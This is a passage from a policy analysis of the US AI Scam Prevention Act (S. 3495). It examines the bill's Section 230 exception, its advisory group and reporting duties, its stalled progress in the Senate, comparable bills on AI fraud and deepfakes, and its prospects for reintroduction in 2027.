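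Suppose Claire then texts an advertisement with a booking link to everyone on the customer list. The TCPA's autodialer ban does not currently require consent for this text, because a system that works from a list is generally not an autodialer under *Duguid*. Under the bill, the company would probably need consent to send it, and the text would have to begin by disclosing the use of AI.

### The exception to Section 230

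Section 230 of the Communications Act shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The bill would add an exception for the Telemarketing Act and the Telemarketing Sales Rule. An online service accused of assisting deceptive telemarketing could no longer use Section 230 as a defence.

The exception does not cover the bill's own impersonation ban, which is separate from the Telemarketing Act. If the FTC accused a social media company of substantially assisting scammers by running advertisements with a celebrity's cloned face, the company could still invoke Section 230. A voice-cloning company would have a weaker defence, because Section 230 protects services only from liability for other people's content, and the company's own software generates the speech.

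The exception also omits the TCPA. An online service sued under both the Telemarketing Act and the TCPA over the same texts could therefore try to use Section 230 as a defense against only the TCPA claim.

### The advisory group

Section 5 would create an Artificial Intelligence Scams Advisory Group for five years, and the heads of the FTC and FCC would chair it jointly. The Treasury Secretary, the Attorney General and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would also serve, or send someone in their place. The FTC would choose the other members from the retail, gift card, telecommunications, wire transfer and consumer advocacy sectors.

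The group would review the materials that shops, financial firms and wire-transfer companies use to train staff to spot AI scams, and would write model materials to fill any gaps. It would also report to Congress each year and could recommend new laws.

Much of this would repeat earlier work. In 2022, the FTC set up the Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group, as the Stop Senior Scams Act required. That group also brought together government, industry and consumer advocates, and it produced principles for training employees and best practices against gift card fraud. The FTC told the Senate in April 2026 that it had completed its work under that law in 2025. The new group would differ mainly in its focus on AI, the FCC's role as co-chair and the yearly recommendations to Congress.

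The earlier group, which relied on voluntary cooperation, also tried to increase the sharing of data about scam texts, but its members reached no consensus. The FTC reported that banks and phone companies disagreed about what data they could share on texts that impersonate banks. The bill would not let the new group compel anyone to share data, and it does not include banks among the five sectors, so they might not have a representative.

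AI developers and social media companies are not on the list either, a serious omission for a group about AI scams. Investment scams account for most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's count, and the FTC says people most often report first encountering investment scammers on social media. Training shop assistants to question large gift card purchases would do little to prevent those losses.

### Reports, complaints and deadlines

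The FTC would have to report to Congress within 180 days, and then every year, on the number and types of AI scams it has identified. It would also have to recommend policies to prevent them, especially scams that use voice clones. The FTC's published totals do not separate out AI fraud, so this report could provide figures they lack. However, the bill does not require the FTC to ask people about AI when they report a scam. Unless it chose to ask, the agency might count only the cases its staff happened to notice.

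Other parts of section 5 are optional. The FTC "may" add AI scams to its web portal, searchable by region and type, and set up procedures to acknowledge complaints and share them immediately with law enforcement. It started a similar service for older people in April 2026, connecting callers who report significant fraud directly with the Justice Department's National Elder Fraud Hotline, which assigns them a case manager. The FTC says victims have a better chance of recovering money if they report a scam within two or three days.

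Section 3(b) makes a smaller change, adding AI scams to the information covered by the law that established the FTC's Senior Fraud Advisory Office. The office already monitors new types of fraud against older people and helps warn the public about them, so the change would mostly confirm that its work includes AI scams.

The FCC must already report to Congress each year on robocalls. The bill would extend this report to unlawful texts and give the FCC 270 days to issue regulations for that change and some related ones. The FTC received 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in the 2025 fiscal year, down more than 52 percent from 2021. The FTC credits its enforcement, but some callers may have switched to texting, and counting texts would help show whether they have.

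The 270-day deadline does not apply to the disclosure duties. The bill also does not add subsection (k) to the provisions that the FCC's yearly report must cover, so Congress might not learn how often the FCC enforces the new duty.

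## Support, rival bills and progress in Congress

By August 2026, S. 3495 had made no recorded progress since 16 December 2025, when Klobuchar introduced it and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. To become law, a bill usually needs approval from a committee, then both chambers, then the president. Committees vote on bills at sessions called markups, where members can also amend the text. Most bills do not get a markup, and the chair largely decides which ones do.

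Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 3495*, a page that helps people write to their representatives, lists the referral as the latest action. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, labels the bill "Introduced" and lists no House companion (a matching bill in the other chamber). Steptoe gives the same label to the NO FAKES Act, which a Senate committee had approved in June, so the label alone does not show whether a bill has advanced in committee. In May, Capito was still the only cosponsor of S. 3495, and the bill had not had a roll-call vote.

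The Commerce Committee was still approving bills on 16 September, when it voted 18 to 10 for a bill by its chair, Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, that would let people sue over government pressure to remove speech from online platforms. Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) does not mention S. 3495. Cruz promised that the next markup would include a bill removing Section 230 protection from platforms that make certain content decisions in response to government communications. Some members are evidently open to new exceptions to Section 230, although this one does not concern fraud.

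S. 3495 will lapse if it has not become law by noon on 3 January 2027, when the 119th Congress ends. Congressional leaders sometimes attach small bills to large spending or defence packages in the final weeks, but S. 3495 is an unlikely candidate because it has one cosponsor and no House companion. Even committee approval would not guarantee a floor vote. In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

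### Endorsements and opposition

The sponsors' press releases list no outside endorsements. Senators' offices usually advertise such support, so Klobuchar and Capito had probably not assembled a coalition by December 2025. Groups may have taken positions on the bill since then.

The NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over AI copies of their voice and appearance, has organised backers. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, lists endorsements from the main trade groups for record labels and film studios, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and YouTube. Performers and record labels know that they have voices and faces to protect, while the people who would gain most from S. 3495 do not yet know that they will be targets of fraud.

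Opposition would probably focus on clause (C). When the FTC proposed liability for suppliers in 2024, a technology investor and a trade group contested that liability but supported a ban on impersonating individuals.

### The main alternatives

At least six other bills in the same Congress address AI fraud or the fakes that scammers use.

| Bill | Main approach | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
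| AI Scam Prevention Act (S. 3495) | Civil bans, supplier liability, disclosure, advisory group | Senate Commerce Committee since December 2025 |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act (S. 3982) | Criminal penalties, civil ban, working group | Senate Commerce Committee since March 2026 |
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act (H.R. 6306) | Higher criminal penalties | "Introduced" in August 2026 |
| SCAM Act (S. 3774) | Duties on platforms that sell advertising | "Introduced" in August 2026 |
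| QUIET Act (S. 3354) | Disclosure in robocalls, higher penalties | Senate Commerce Committee since December 2025 |
| Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act (S. 2117) | Task force | Senate Banking Committee since June 2025 |
| NO FAKES Act (S. 4591) | Individual right over digital copies, removal duty for platforms | Approved by the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026 |

Congress has moved faster on fake sexual images than on fraud. The only enacted law in Steptoe's tracker is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. In January 2026, the Senate also passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit forgeries sue. Congress may have moved faster on these images because fraud was already a crime however it was committed, while the law on sexual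 deepfakes had clearer gaps.

### Criminal penalties

The closest rival to S. 3495 is the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which Senators Tim Sheehy (R-Montana) and Lisa Blunt Rochester (D-Delaware) introduced on 4 March 2026. Congressman Vern Buchanan's office announced a House companion, which he sponsors with Darren Soto (D-Florida).

The U.S. Senate's *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* would make it a crime to pose as someone in a "digital impersonation" with intent to defraud a person of money or anything else of value. Offenders could go to prison for up to three years and would forfeit their proceeds. Threatening to commit the offence to extort or intimidate someone would carry the same prison term. The bill would also ban the same conduct under civil law. The FTC would enforce that ban as it would section 3(a) of S. 3495, and could seek refunds and civil penalties.

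The two bills would cover different scams. Sheehy and Blunt Rochester's bill covers imaginary people as well as real ones, so unlike clause (B) of S. 3495, it would apply to a romance scammer who appears on video with an AI-generated face that belongs to nobody. But it applies only if a reasonable person could not distinguish the fake from an authentic recording or, for an imaginary person, from a recording of a real one. A crude voice clone could fail that test even if it fooled a frightened grandmother on a bad phone line, and S. 3495 has no such requirement.

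The Sheehy bill has no equivalent of clause (C). It would also let companies that merely provide access to a network use an existing defence against the new charge. In the example of the grandson's cloned voice, the caller would face prison, but the cloning service would be liable only if it counted as an accomplice under ordinary criminal law. Technology companies would probably find this easier to accept than S. 3495.

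Unlike S. 3495, the Sheehy bill specifically addresses scammers abroad. It would give American courts jurisdiction over the crime wherever the offender is. Within 90 days, the FTC would have to list the ten foreign countries where the most violations originate, and it could then negotiate agreements with them on police cooperation. The FTC would not have to reach any agreements, and governments that tolerate scam operations have little reason to sign one.

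Buchanan's office says the bill "makes clear" that people who use AI to defraud Americans will face prosecution, though prosecutors can already charge most cloned-voice scams as wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The bill's three-year offence adds little when they can prove the fraud, and it also requires them to prove intent to defraud. The civil ban and the work with foreign police would probably matter more.

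The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn, would raise the penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. Lieu has also included prison terms for AI-assisted fraud in a much broader bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, according to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. Longer sentences, like larger civil penalties, may deter few scammers if enforcers cannot find them.

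### Duties on platforms

The SCAM Act, which Ruben Gallego sponsors in the Senate, targets advertising. A platform would break the law if it accepted payment for a fraudulent advertisement without taking reasonable steps to keep the advertisement from appearing. Platforms would have to verify advertisers' identities, try to detect deceptive advertisements and let users report them. These duties would apply whether or not an advertisement used AI.

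The SCAM Act is better suited than S. 3495 to investment scams, the largest category in the FBI's count of AI-related losses. If a scammer bought an advertisement in which an AI clone of a celebrity recommended a fake cryptocurrency fund, the platform could still invoke Section 230 under S. 3495, while under the SCAM Act the case would depend on the platform's own checks. The SCAM Act would not address scams that consist only of a phone call.

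The NO FAKES Act would give people a right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance, with exemptions for uses such as news coverage. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint, and the person who posted one could contest its removal. The bill would override state laws on digital replicas, except for rights to sue that existed by 2 January 2025.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the act on 18 June 2026, as Roll Call reported in *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Some senators had raised free speech concerns but believed they could resolve them before a full Senate vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

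Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, argued that AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass", in a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). The bill could help a celebrity remove a fake investment advertisement. It would be much less useful against a live call, because there is nothing online to remove and the victim may have lost the money before anyone identifies the voice as a clone. The new right would also belong to the person whose voice the scammer copied, who is often not the person who lost money.

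### Disclosure and study groups

The QUIET Act overlaps most with section 4 of S. 3495. John Curtis of Utah sponsors the Senate version, which went to the Commerce Committee on 4 December 2025, 12 days before Klobuchar's bill, according to FastDemocracy's *S 3354*. The QUIET Act's disclosure duty is narrower than the one in S. 3495 because it covers only robocalls. Unlike S. 3495, the QUIET Act would also raise the penalties for certain violations involving impersonation by AI voice or text message.

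Three of the bills would set up expert groups. The task force in the U.S. Senate's *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (2025) would report to Congress on AI in financial services. The group in S. 3495 would focus on training staff in shops and payment firms. The Sheehy bill's working group would include financial firms, social media platforms and scientists who specialise in generating or detecting fakes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run the working group and publish best practices within a year.

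That membership makes the Sheehy group better suited to recognising and tracing fakes. The Klobuchar group could do more when victims are about to pay, since a trained cashier may be the last person able to stop them from paying.

### The Aging Committee's hearing

The Senate Aging Committee held a hearing on AI scams in July 2026. IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026) describes a bipartisan warning that deepfakes, cloned voices and AI chatbots are exposing older Americans to increasingly sophisticated fraud. The findings section of S. 3495 also states that deepfakes and chatbots make scams easier to commit.

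Older victims reported losing nearly $2.4 billion to financial abuse in 2024, according to PBS News' *Older Americans face financial fraud* (2026), which covers a separate bill on the subject. The Aging Committee can investigate and publicise such fraud, but it cannot send legislation to the Senate floor. The hearing could therefore increase pressure for a law without moving S. 3495 out of the Commerce Committee.

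### Reintroduction in 2027

If S. 3495 lapses, a senator can introduce the same text in the next Congress, where it would get a new number and return to committee. The bill would lose little progress, since no committee had approved it by August. The NO FAKES Act would lose its committee approval if it lapsed.

Klobuchar cannot lead the bill through the new Congress because she was elected governor of Minnesota on 3 November 2026 and takes office on 4 January, a day after that Congress begins. If she resigned from the Senate early, the current governor, Tim Walz, could choose her temporary replacement, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026). She has indicated that she will make the appointment herself, CBS News reports in *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor* (2026).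 The appointee would serve until a special election in November 2027 and could take up the bill, but would have less than a year to work on it.

Capito is the obvious person to reintroduce the bill. She won a third term on the same day, with President Trump's endorsement, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Shelley Capito wins reelection to U.S. Senate from West Virginia* (2026). She is also the fourth-ranking Republican in the Senate (McElhinny, *Capito wins re-election to third U.S. Senate term*, 2026). Her support could help the bill win Republican votes and the president's signature, which it would still need.

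Democrats will control the Senate from January, so they will chair its committees and decide which bills get a markup. Capito would benefit from a new Democratic partner, preferably one on the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell of Washington, its senior Democrat, is the likely next chair. She has unveiled a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That framework could compete with fraud bills for the committee's time.

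The Sheehy bill is better placed for a second attempt. Both its sponsors sit on the Commerce Committee (*Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act*, Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026), and both won six-year terms in 2024. The bill already has a House version, and Blunt Rochester will belong to the new majority. The bill's provisions are largely compatible with those of S. 3495, so Capito could also try to amend it to add supplier liability or the disclosure duties.
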